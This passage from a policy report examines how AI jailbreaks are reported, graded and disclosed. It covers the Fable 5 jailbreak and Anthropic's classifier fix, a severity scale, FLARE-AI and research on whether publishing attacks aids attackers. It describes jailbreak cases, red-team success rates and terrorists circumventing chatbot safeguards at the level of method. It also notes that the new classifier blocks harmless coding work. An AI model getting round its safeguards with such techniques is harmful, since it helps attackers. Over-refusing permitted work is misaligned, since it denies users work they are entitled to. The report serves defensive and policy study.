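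Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The classifier did fix it, at least for the exact technique, but it also made the model worse for defenders by blocking more harmless coding work. The company's July list of benign uses, which the classifiers are not supposed to block, includes debugging and the repair of simple or known flaws. The company didn't say how much more harmless work the classifier blocks, so users can't weigh that against the 99%.

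The benefit is also smaller than one might expect from the 99% figure. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the repair mostly changes which Anthropic model answers the request. It protects the public only where Fable 5 can find something that Opus 4.8 can't, and Amazon's examples didn't test those cases.

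Anthropic wants to give verified professionals more freedom, which would reduce the disruption strict classifiers cause. In July it said it would block high-risk security work such as penetration testing, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission, until it could better restrict access to trusted users. In October it introduced three levels of access for approved security users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which describes them, lists newer Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable.

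To get its models back, Anthropic also promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new defences. If officials had received such a notice on Thursday, with Anthropic's comparison attached, the argument on Friday would at least have been about evidence.

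### Grading severity

Neither the two sides nor the commentators had a common way to describe how bad the jailbreak was. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. That description would fit both a trick that exposes textbook bugs and one that makes the model help a skilled criminal.

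In response, Anthropic is drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the design to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
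|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
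| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

The total gives one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak has produced a dangerous flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

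Capability gain is scored first, and a zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0 regardless of the other three. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe because the attacker would have gained a great deal. The same finding today would rate zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

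*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two more of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to one that produces a simple database attack found in common tutorials.

On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would also be rated CJS-0, because weaker models gave the same results. This rating depends entirely on the rule about capability gain, since the wording was so ordinary that anyone might have typed it, and the jailbreak would score high for discoverability. A developer that has just lost its product over a jailbreak has an obvious interest in a scale that would have rated the jailbreak as harmless. Amazon helped draft the scale, which makes it harder to dismiss as Anthropic defending itself. The underlying idea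 is sound, because a government gains little by recalling one model if a criminal can get the same help from eight others.

This way of scoring has a weakness when several models are unsafe. If five popular models already help people write malicious software, a jailbreak that makes a sixth do so gives attackers no new ability and could score zero. Each developer could then use the other models to justify a low score. The score would be fair for the single jailbreak but wouldn't show how much harm the models do together. A developer could correct this by using its power to raise the grade, but it would have to choose to give a jailbreak of its own model a more serious rating.

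### How publication raises the score

Because of the discoverability axis, a jailbreak's severity depends partly on whether its finder publishes it. A strong jailbreak that a trusted researcher needed months to find and has reported privately scores zero for discoverability. If the researcher posts it online, it gets full marks on that axis, and the higher total may move it up a level. The score rises because many more people can now use the jailbreak, even though the model and the technique haven't changed.

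This is a reasonable measure of danger, and it fits the test that Maple and colleagues propose for releases. The axis also implies some freedom to publish, because a jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 after publication, and one that people would find by chance anyway already has the maximum score for discoverability.

Anthropic proposes using the score to decide what to fix first. This is a problem because a jailbreak that its finder keeps private scores lower than the same jailbreak posted on X, and may wait longer for a fix. Someone in Barton-Cooper's position could raise the priority of a neglected report by publishing it, which Anthropic surely doesn't want to encourage. One remedy would be to score private reports by how soon others are likely to find the same technique, regardless of whether the finder has kept it secret.

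CNAS had proposed four axes a few days earlier. On its "diffusion" axis, publication also makes a jailbreak more severe, but publishing a technique is distinguished from publishing a ready-made prompt. That would suit a limited release like AISI's in February. Another CNAS axis covers depth, from a single answer to a long task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's scale doesn't measure this separately. CNAS wants government bodies to assess severity, whereas Anthropic's scale lets developers grade jailbreaks of their own products.

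Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join in and the work to extend beyond cyberattacks. Anthropic still describes the scale on its page as an early draft. The Frontier Model Forum's November scale uses similar criteria and probably grew out of the same work, since Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum.

### A channel without an NDA

On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in August, are far looser than those of the company's biology bounty. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Finders may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

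These terms are close to coordinated disclosure as CERT/CC practises it, and they settle whether a finder may warn other companies, which the biology bounty's NDA leaves unclear. They seem to lack a deadline, however. The description doesn't make clear who decides if Anthropic and a finder can't agree on a disclosure date, so disclosure could come to require Anthropic's approval.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure led Anthropic to open this channel, since it keeps its process for biological and chemical weapons closed even though those risks are no smaller. The timing supports their suspicion. A more defensible reason for the difference is that a leaked biology jailbreak may do longer-lasting harm, because software owners can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a toxin. That would justify strict secrecy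 about prompts and answers, but not about the jailbreak's existence once Anthropic has fixed it.

The channel doesn't pay, which may limit the reports it receives. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without legitimate and well-paid ways to report, a malicious person who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market. An unpaid channel suits academics, who want to publish, and companies that already pay their researchers. It offers less to people who live on bounties. They may prefer 0DIN, which pays for some jailbreaks of Claude but controls when they become public.

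Anthropic has promised to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid, it will start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has set no response time for less severe jailbreaks.

### Jailbreakers who post in public

Some people who find flaws in AI safeguards post their results on X instead of using a reporting channel. The best known calls himself Pliny the Liberator. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, he claimed that he had jailbroken it with the help of several AI agents and obtained answers on sensitive cyber and chemistry topics.

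OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak, because it had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects. The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. If a model answers a request that its training should have led it to refuse, one safeguard has failed even though the classifiers have not. But Anthropic relies on the classifiers to stop the worst answers, so a technique that leaves them intact is much less alarming. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* concluded that the public evidence remained disputed. Screenshots can't resolve the dispute, because readers see only what the poster selects and can't tell how many attempts failed.

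Pliny also posted what he said were Fable 5's internal instructions, the guidance on how to behave that the model receives before a user types anything. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the file is genuine or complete. The post matters little for safety, because Anthropic publishes such instructions itself and doesn't count their exposure as a cybersecurity risk.

Within the same few days, Anthropic faced two claims that someone had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Pliny made one openly, which led to a public argument, while Amazon's private report led to the model being taken offline. Public evidence doesn't show that Amazon's jailbreak was the more dangerous one. Officials listened to Amazon because they knew and trusted it. That is understandable when they have only hours to decide, but it means that the effect of a report depends heavily on who makes it.

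Barton-Cooper and Gleave list attention, retaliation and the wish to force a quick fix as reasons people post their findings openly. They blame the NDAs for leaving many jailbreakers to choose between permanent silence and posting on X. They also warn that a company can provoke public disclosure by threatening people who find vulnerabilities or breaking promises to them, and cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. Public posting informs attackers too, but it lets customers learn of a possible weakness without the developer's permission.

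Anthropic's cyber channel gives such people a third option, which is to report first and publish later under their own names. It opened too late for Pliny's claim in June, and it would have covered the cyber part of that claim but not the chemistry part.

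## FLARE-AI, shared reporting and legal protection

Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks lets finders warn other companies, but the finders have to contact each one themselves. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms, which is why many finders tell only one company. Finding out which companies' models are affected is also legally risky, because trying the jailbreak on each model probably breaks that company's terms of use.

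On 1 July 2026 the three of them and their colleagues released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free web form meant to send one report to everyone affected. It saves a lot of paperwork but gives the person who found the flaw no legal protection, and companies can still ignore the reports.

### From a safe harbour to a shared form

The group began in 2024 with *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, in which Longpre and others argued that good-faith research into AI flaws deserved legal protection. That year, Ghosh and two other researchers argued for extending coordinated disclosure from security flaws to safety problems.

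The group then tested its ideas with hundreds of people at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Participants received a description of what the model was for and which flaws were in scope. They had to support their reports with statistics, and an independent panel mediated disputes. The trial is a useful precedent because Anthropic's and OpenAI's private bounties offer participants no such panel.

In March 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors set out a fuller plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They named three obstacles: researchers had no habit of reporting AI flaws, companies offered few places to report them, and outside testers had no legal protection. They wanted researchers to file standardised reports and developers to open disclosure programmes covering every kind of flaw. The paper included a report template and wording that companies could adopt to protect researchers. Longpre and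 Appel also called for shared infrastructure to coordinate the reports.

FLARE-AI is the part of this plan that researchers could build without the companies' permission. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. The forms had little in common. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports.

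Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to. Organisations that receive reports consider this critical for deciding which to handle first, since a jailbreak already posted on X needs a faster response. The researchers interviewed often didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and knew even less about CERT/CC.

### What a reporter fills in

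The form has eight steps and begins by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Someone reporting a new jailbreak for cyberattacks would normally answer no, yes and no, and would then see the questions for a vulnerability report. Someone reporting that a chatbot had encouraged a relative's delusions would see different questions.

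A reporter can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. Optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how reliably it appears, and plans for publication. Developers had asked for the exact version of the model and how the reporter accessed it, because the same Claude model may be available through Anthropic's website, its API and another company's product. If a report names only "Claude", engineers have to guess which safeguards failed.

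If the answer to the third question is yes, the form rejects the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime for any purpose, so a company's promise not to sue would offer little protection. Child-safety experts had suggested also accepting a separate report without the illegal material, but the published design blocks the whole report. This is safer for the reporter, but it means that FLARE-AI won't alert the developer of the faulty model.

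After completing the form, the reporter can download the report and send it manually, or choose recipients from a list, some of which the form preselects. If the reporter has tagged a particular model, the list includes its developer, along with suitable security bodies and databases. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can load it into their own tracking systems instead of retyping it.

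FLARE-AI's routing makes it easy to warn many companies, but the reporter has to know which models are affected. The sample report in Longpre and colleagues' paper describes the 2024 attack that recovered part of OpenAI's models. It lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as the only affected system, and OpenAI and a general flaw database as the recipients. The researchers behind the real attack had notified several services, and Google's was vulnerable too. A reporter who filled in the form like the sample would have left Google out.

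### What CERT/CC can do with a report

CERT/CC could take over some of that work. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC handles software flaws. CERT/CC staff and an AI security team at the same institute review each report sent through this connection. If they think disclosure is warranted, they arrange it with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into their products.

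They can also publish a vulnerability note and assign the flaw a CVE number, an identifier from the common catalogue of software flaws. The number lets a bank and its software supplier confirm that they are discussing the same problem. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the institute and advised the FLARE-AI team, says this will make it possible to examine flaws across platforms, which a finder who has looked at only one model can't do.

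However, the tools may suit jailbreaks poorly. A CVE entry is most useful when it tells people which version is faulty and which is safe. Developers can change hosted models without users noticing, and Longpre and colleagues point out that a flaw may then be impossible to reproduce. CSET has warned that repairs to machine-learning systems are often only partial, and that disclosures should therefore emphasise limiting the damage over patching. A note about a jailbreak might have to advise a company to restrict what its chatbot can do instead of installing an update.

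CERT/CC's 45-day deadline could matter more than its catalogue, because no AI developer controls the deadline. But the university's announcement doesn't make clear whether the deadline applies to jailbreaks, and CERT/CC can decline a case. A jailbreak that gets a model to give chemical weapons advice and has no good fix would be a strong candidate for an exception to the deadline.

### Who helped, and who receives the reports

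Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta but not SpaceXAI. Most of the organisations were North American or European.

Security researchers in the group tested early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had found. They wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted a long one, so the form has six compulsory fields and many optional ones. The team made contact details optional. It also asked reporters to rate harm to individuals and harm to society separately, because flattery that seems trivial in one conversation may matter a great deal across millions. In a change that bears directly on legal risk, the team renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations", because the old label seemed to imply that the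 reporter had done something wrong.

Being consulted on FLARE-AI did not commit anyone to accept its reports. At launch it was a demo that delivered reports only to "a few organizations", which Zhu and colleagues did not name in their announcement. Carnegie Mellon says CERT/CC is connected. For other recipients, the demo produced a list of addressees and a file to download, so a finder who wanted to reach every developer still had to send some reports themselves.

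There seem to be no public figures on how many people have used FLARE-AI since. Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and leave that to future work. So far, the evidence that it helps is its designers' reasoning and the reactions of people who tried prototypes.

### A clearinghouse would do more and store more

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave called FLARE-AI a concrete first step towards an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. The clearinghouse would accept reports year-round and grade them on a scale agreed with the leading developers. Outside specialists would check whether answers that looked dangerous really were. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for developers to make a reasonable fix.

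After the embargo, the clearinghouse would pay finders from a fund supplied by the developers and help them publish under their own names. It would also publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and how long the fixes took. In June 2026 three members of Congress introduced a more modest public scheme, H.R. 9333. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary reporting programme and set up a national database of AI flaws.

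| | FLARE-AI | Proposed clearinghouse | H.R. 9333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates severity | The reporter, then each recipient | The clearinghouse, with specialists | Undecided |
| Embargo | The reporter can ask for one | A limited period for all affected developers | NIST would help develop norms |
| Payment to finders | None | Yes, from developers' money | None |
| Reporter's identity | Can stay secret | Checked | Undecided |
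| Lasting record | None held centrally | Figures for each model | National database |

The time-to-fix figures may be the most valuable part of the clearinghouse proposal. Developers can currently take as long as they like to fix a privately reported flaw, because customers never learn about it. Publishing the average delay would embarrass slow developers without revealing how any jailbreak works. But the figures could be misleading, because a developer could lower its average by quickly blocking the exact prompt in each report without fixing the underlying weakness, as OpenAI did with the attack on ChatGPT's training data.

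Such figures require a central record, which FLARE-AI deliberately lacks. Longpre and colleagues worry that attackers would target a collection of unrepaired flaws, so by default their system doesn't keep the reports that pass through it. This precaution is sensible, but without stored reports, no one can use the system to check which developers never answered or whether many people have reported the same trick in slightly different words. Such duplicate reports were one of the problems the security researchers raised.

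The precaution may also be hard to maintain as the tool grows. The paper's technical appendix describes recipients searching for reports, exporting them in bulk and sending status updates to finders, all of which would seem to require storing reports somewhere. Sending one report to a dozen organisations already creates a dozen copies, each protected only by its recipient's security. The appendix proposes giving public databases less detail than developers get, which would help a good deal.

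The clearinghouse would be a far more valuable target for attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to host shared datasets of jailbreaks for training classifiers, so a single break-in could expose working attacks on every major model. They mention secure hosting but give no design for it. The clearinghouse could store case records (dates, severity and developers' responses) separately from the prompts, and delete the prompts once developers have copies. It could then still publish its figures, and a break-in would expose much less.

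Identity checks would keep out some criminals hoping to exploit the system, but they would also deter finders who fear legal action from a developer. FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports, but nobody can ask an anonymous finder follow-up questions or agree on a publication date with them, and the clearinghouse could hardly pay them.

Funding is another difficulty. If developers paid for the bounties, they could threaten to withdraw when the statistics looked bad, just as they can stop inviting a tester who displeases them. Public money isn't necessarily steadier. In May 2026, *Policy Pulse* noted that an 11-month extension of the contract behind the CVE catalogue had expired in March, and it was still watching for news of what would follow.

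### Why a company may prefer not to answer

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, says in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that such schemes often receive large numbers of reports, many of them minor, and need backing from credible and authoritative organisations. CERT/CC provides some of that authority, but it can't make a developer fix a model. Piao and colleagues also found that many AI vendors have no reporting channel.

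Companies may also have a legal motive for silence. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that firms avoid documenting harm because plaintiffs can demand the documents in court. He founded the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI, and had hoped that companies would contribute to it, but eight years later few do. He points to a March 2026 trial over social media addiction, in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, and to about two thousand similar lawsuits that are pending.

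Barton-Cooper and Gleave apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks. If a developer acknowledges a report and someone later uses the jailbreak to hurt people, the acknowledgement shows that the developer knew. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from AI, though it later withdrew its support. The testimony is good evidence that developers care about liability, but it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits explains any particular unanswered email, which could also be due to understaffing.

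Shared reporting could weaken this motive. A developer may hope that a report emailed only to it will never surface. If CERT/CC also holds a dated copy, the company's knowledge is on record even if it ignores the report, and a jury might well think worse of a company that did nothing than of one that tried to fix the problem. But that prospect might also make developers reluctant to connect to FLARE-AI.

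McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing from it. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, which officials and companies are already used to sharing, and to add other safety problems later. A jailbreak falls between security incidents and other safety problems because it involves an attacker, but the victim may be someone who has never used the product.

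The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would keep reporting voluntary and wouldn't force companies to respond. It would give NIST three years to report to Congress on the programme's progress. The bill's definition of a flaw is almost word for word the one that Longpre and colleagues use, and Knight reports that members of their group were consulted on the bill. A university or research institute could run the database instead of NIST. Having a university run it might reassure developers, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which took Fable 5 off the market.

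### What protects the finder

AI developers have largely not provided the safe harbour called for in 2024, at least for jailbreaks. A security programme's safe harbour normally covers only the testing that the programme invites, so, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, it may not apply where the developer excludes jailbreaks. A researcher who reports a jailbreak could therefore lose their account for the work described in the report, even if the company's security page promises safe harbour.

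One company's safe harbour also doesn't bind other companies. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak on a model whose developer offers a safe harbour, and wants to know whether four competitors' models share the weakness. Testing them may break four more sets of terms, with no protection from those developers. The cautious choice is to test one model and report to one company, the habit FLARE-AI was built to change. A safe harbour with the same wording across developers would do more for shared reporting than another improvement to the form.

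Public law gives researchers only partial protection. US copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works, and Longpre and colleagues describe the Copyright Office's exemptions for security researchers as limited allowances. *Policy Pulse* lists October 2027 for the office's next cycle, so anyone who needs a broader exemption may have a long wait. An exemption also wouldn't stop a developer from closing a researcher's account, because the account depends on a contract.

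H.R. 9333 offers finders no immunity, and the states seem unlikely to fill the gap soon. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI and found that they regulate developers but provide no safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work. One of them, in Michigan, would require developers to plan for any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A nervous developer might treat an honest researcher's scan as the start of such an attack. Researchers who use models to test other software are in a somewhat different position from those who jailbreak the models themselves, but many people do both.

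European rules also concentrate on what companies must do. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to set up a process for coordinated disclosure. Their duty to report flaws and incidents to the authorities was due to begin on 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. These duties give people who find software flaws someone to report them to, but it is less clear that they cover a jailbreak of a chatbot running on its developer's servers. A company can also have a duty to receive reports without promising not to punish the people who send them.

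In the meantime, testers have to rely on pressure and anonymity. Transluce reserves the right to give no notice to developers that don't offer a safe harbour, and an organisation with lawyers can take that risk. A student working alone is more likely to leave the name field blank, which FLARE-AI allows. But the report may still contain session identifiers and steps to reproduce the attack. These are often the details that most help a developer fix the jailbreak, and the developer could also use them to trace the student's account.

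## Evidence on whether published attacks help defenders or attackers

Researchers who break safeguards have given developers between three and 90 days' notice, and many have justified their choice by analogy with software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against reasoning this way in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, three years before the Carnegie Mellon attack. They were responding to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI took the idea of staged disclosure from software security, as its critics did the argument that secrecy protects nobody.

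Shevlane and Dafoe replied that the balance between attackers and defenders varies from field to field, and listed the conditions it depends on. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking mainly of tools that imitate people, such as voice cloning, where defence means changing how people recognise one another. Jailbreaks attack computer systems, which are easier to change than social habits, so the conditions they listed are more useful for assessing jailbreak research than their conclusion is.

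### What the balance depends on

Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers, or if they can't understand or apply it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use an attack but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

The form of a release determines whom it helps. A new idea mostly helps people who were close to having it themselves, while working code helps less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. A prompt that can be pasted into a chatbot can help almost anyone. But a jailbreak supplies only answers, which may be most of what a criminal needs for some cyberattacks, whereas someone who wants a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

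Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that researchers may as well publish because another research group would soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published, so they tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. By this test, the Carnegie Mellon group, Anthropic and AISI had a good argument for publishing only if criminals, rather than fellow academics, would soon have found their attacks. AISI's argument meets the test best because it referred to attackers.

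Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know about the weakness and can use the information, or if it leads more people to look for a solution. An effective fix must also exist and be easy to distribute. Software flaws generally meet these last two conditions, because companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Jailbreaks tend to meet only one of them, and which one depends on the kind of model.

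| Condition | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could find it themselves | Often | Depends on the skill it takes | Same, but they can experiment unobserved |
| An effective fix exists | Usually | For the reported technique, less surely for variants | For the next version |
| The fix spreads easily | Through updates | At once, on the developer's servers | Not to copies already downloaded |

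With a hosted model, usually only the developer can repair the safeguards. Publishing an attack therefore adds little to a private warning unless the developer ignores the warning, other developers have the same weakness, or outsiders can help find a fix. All three have happened. Barton-Cooper's email went unanswered, some jailbreaks work on several models, and Anthropic appealed for help with many-shot jailbreaking.

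### Defences that learn from a few examples

Several experiments have tested whether a developer that knows about one attack can block similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) started with one successful example of each of six known jailbreak methods. A language model then wrote variations on the examples, with 1,000 attempts per method, and the researchers trained a filter on these variations and on harmless requests. They tested the filter in front of three models.

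The filter cut the success rate of new prompts made with the same methods by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of altered versions of the methods, which it had not seen, by 93.6%. Adding the machine-written variations lowered the average success rate across both kinds of test from 12% to about 1.3%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

This is good evidence for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that developers can block a class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But the researchers prepared the altered versions themselves, and nobody studied the new filter to try to get past it. Peng and colleagues accept that attackers who know how the defence works may find ways around it. They also assume that the developer notices the first successful jailbreaks soon and that those do little damage. That is reasonable for scam emails but not for an answer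 that could directly help someone cause a catastrophe.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Meta's widely used filter, Llama Guard, blocked as few as 12% of attacks of a kind it had not been trained on. A filter designed to learn from unfamiliar inputs reached 100% after a median of two updates, twice as fast as Llama Guard did under the same training.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which presents a competing system, argues that AdaptiveGuard learns only when a request looks unusual, so a harmful request in ordinary wording may never trigger an update. It also argues that filters that only store past attacks cope poorly with variants. A competitor has a reason to stress these faults, but the first objection fits the jailbreak Amazon reported in June 2026, which used ordinary wording. Anthropic's fix after that report shows that developers can also train a classifier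 on cases people report to them.

In all these experiments, the defender needs examples of an attack (just one in Peng's), and a private report can supply them. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for telling developers about attacks than for telling everyone. Publication is most useful to people whom the finder of an attack would not think to notify, including academics who build defences. One of the six attacks in Peng's experiment was many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic had published seven months earlier. Peng had funding from Anthropic and might have heard of it anyway, but most researchers could not count on being told privately.

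It is much harder to tell whether publication has made real products safer. The ideal study would compare similar attacks, some published and some reported privately, and measure how fast developers fixed the flaws in each group. Nobody appears to have done this. Developers seldom announce which paper led to which repair, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how NDAs keep bounty findings out of public view. The public record probably leaves out many fixes, including fixes prompted by private reports, so a long list of repairs that followed publication wouldn't show that publication works better than private reporting.

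FAR.AI's ranking of four models offers another kind of rough comparison, because all four developers could have studied most of the techniques it used. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. Publication had thus given all four companies much the same opportunity to defend their models, but Google and SpaceXAI had not made full use of it. Meanwhile, the same papers and forum posts could help anyone who wanted to attack the two weaker models.

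### How long published jailbreaks keep working

If published jailbreaks stop working within days, publishing them does little to help attackers. No public study seems to have directly measured how long they keep working by trying the same prompts on the same service every week, though several come close.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a public website where people posted prompts and voted for those that worked. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3% and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts.

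Public jailbreaks therefore changed slowly enough in 2023 for a filter to keep up. According to Piet and colleagues, a filter is also much quicker to update than a whole model, whose safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. The website helped both attackers and defenders, since beginners could copy a working prompt from it and the researchers could train a defence on the same collection.

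The study provides less evidence about determined attackers. The researchers used the votes to estimate how often people used each prompt, assumed that attackers knew nothing about the filter, and left out automated attacks because few people used them. They expected the retrained filter to do badly against a completely new technique. A second detector, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets the model to answer other harmful questions, was better at spotting attacks like Carnegie Mellon's but worse overall.

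*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Success rates were generally lower on newer models. Some methods also did far worse than their inventors had reported, because the methods changed the harmful request so much that it asked for something else. Earlier graders had counted the models' answers as successes even though they were no use to an attacker. Part of the apparent decline in old jailbreaks may therefore be due to exaggerated original success rates.

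Progress in AI does not always weaken old attacks. Huang and colleagues found that complicated jailbreaks sometimes failed on small models because those models, unlike larger ones, couldn't follow the instructions. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the two families of attack used on all three models succeeded in 8.19% of attempts against Fable 5.1, the newest, compared with 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5.

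In the same study, fixed disguises for a harmful request hardly ever worked on Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. Persuasive methods and those that adapt to the target accounted for 97% of the successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 and 94% of those of Opus 4.8. A published procedure for producing new prompts can remain useful for much longer than a published prompt, which may soon stop working against a well-defended model.

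A prompt that works on one model may fail on the next. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports tests of 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 151 prompts (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on every model. Reliable jailbreaks carried over more often between models built on the same base model. But even between identically trained models, about 11% of prompts reached that rate on one model and not on the other. Publishing a single prompt therefore exposes fewer products than the word "universal" suggests, unless many companies have built on the same open-weight model.

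### Who has used published jailbreaks

Google has the clearest public evidence of attackers copying published jailbreaks. The contents page of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes jailbreak attempts on Gemini as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen only a "handful" of such cases. In one, a government-backed hacking group pasted in public prompts and added simple requests for code. Gemini wrote a short program to convert data from one format to another, then refused to write the same code in another programming language.

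These attackers copied a method and got very little from it. Google was describing attacks on its own product, so it had an interest in presenting the safeguards as effective. It could also report only the jailbreaks it noticed, and successful jailbreaks are harder to notice than those that end in a refusal.

Misuse in general has grown since then. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) described malware that used AI while running, and in May 2026 its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using generative models on an industrial scale. Criminals can get much of this help without a jailbreak by asking for code or translations that look innocent, so the growth alone is not evidence against publishing attacks. In February 2026 Google (2026) had seen no "direct attacks" on leading models by advanced state-backed groups, but it is unclear whether that phrase covers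 jailbreaks.

The most detailed account of an armed group's use of AI chatbots is a study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. The study appeared in July 2026 and is based on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members described using chatbots such as ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek to plan attacks, solve problems with weapons and design explosives. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

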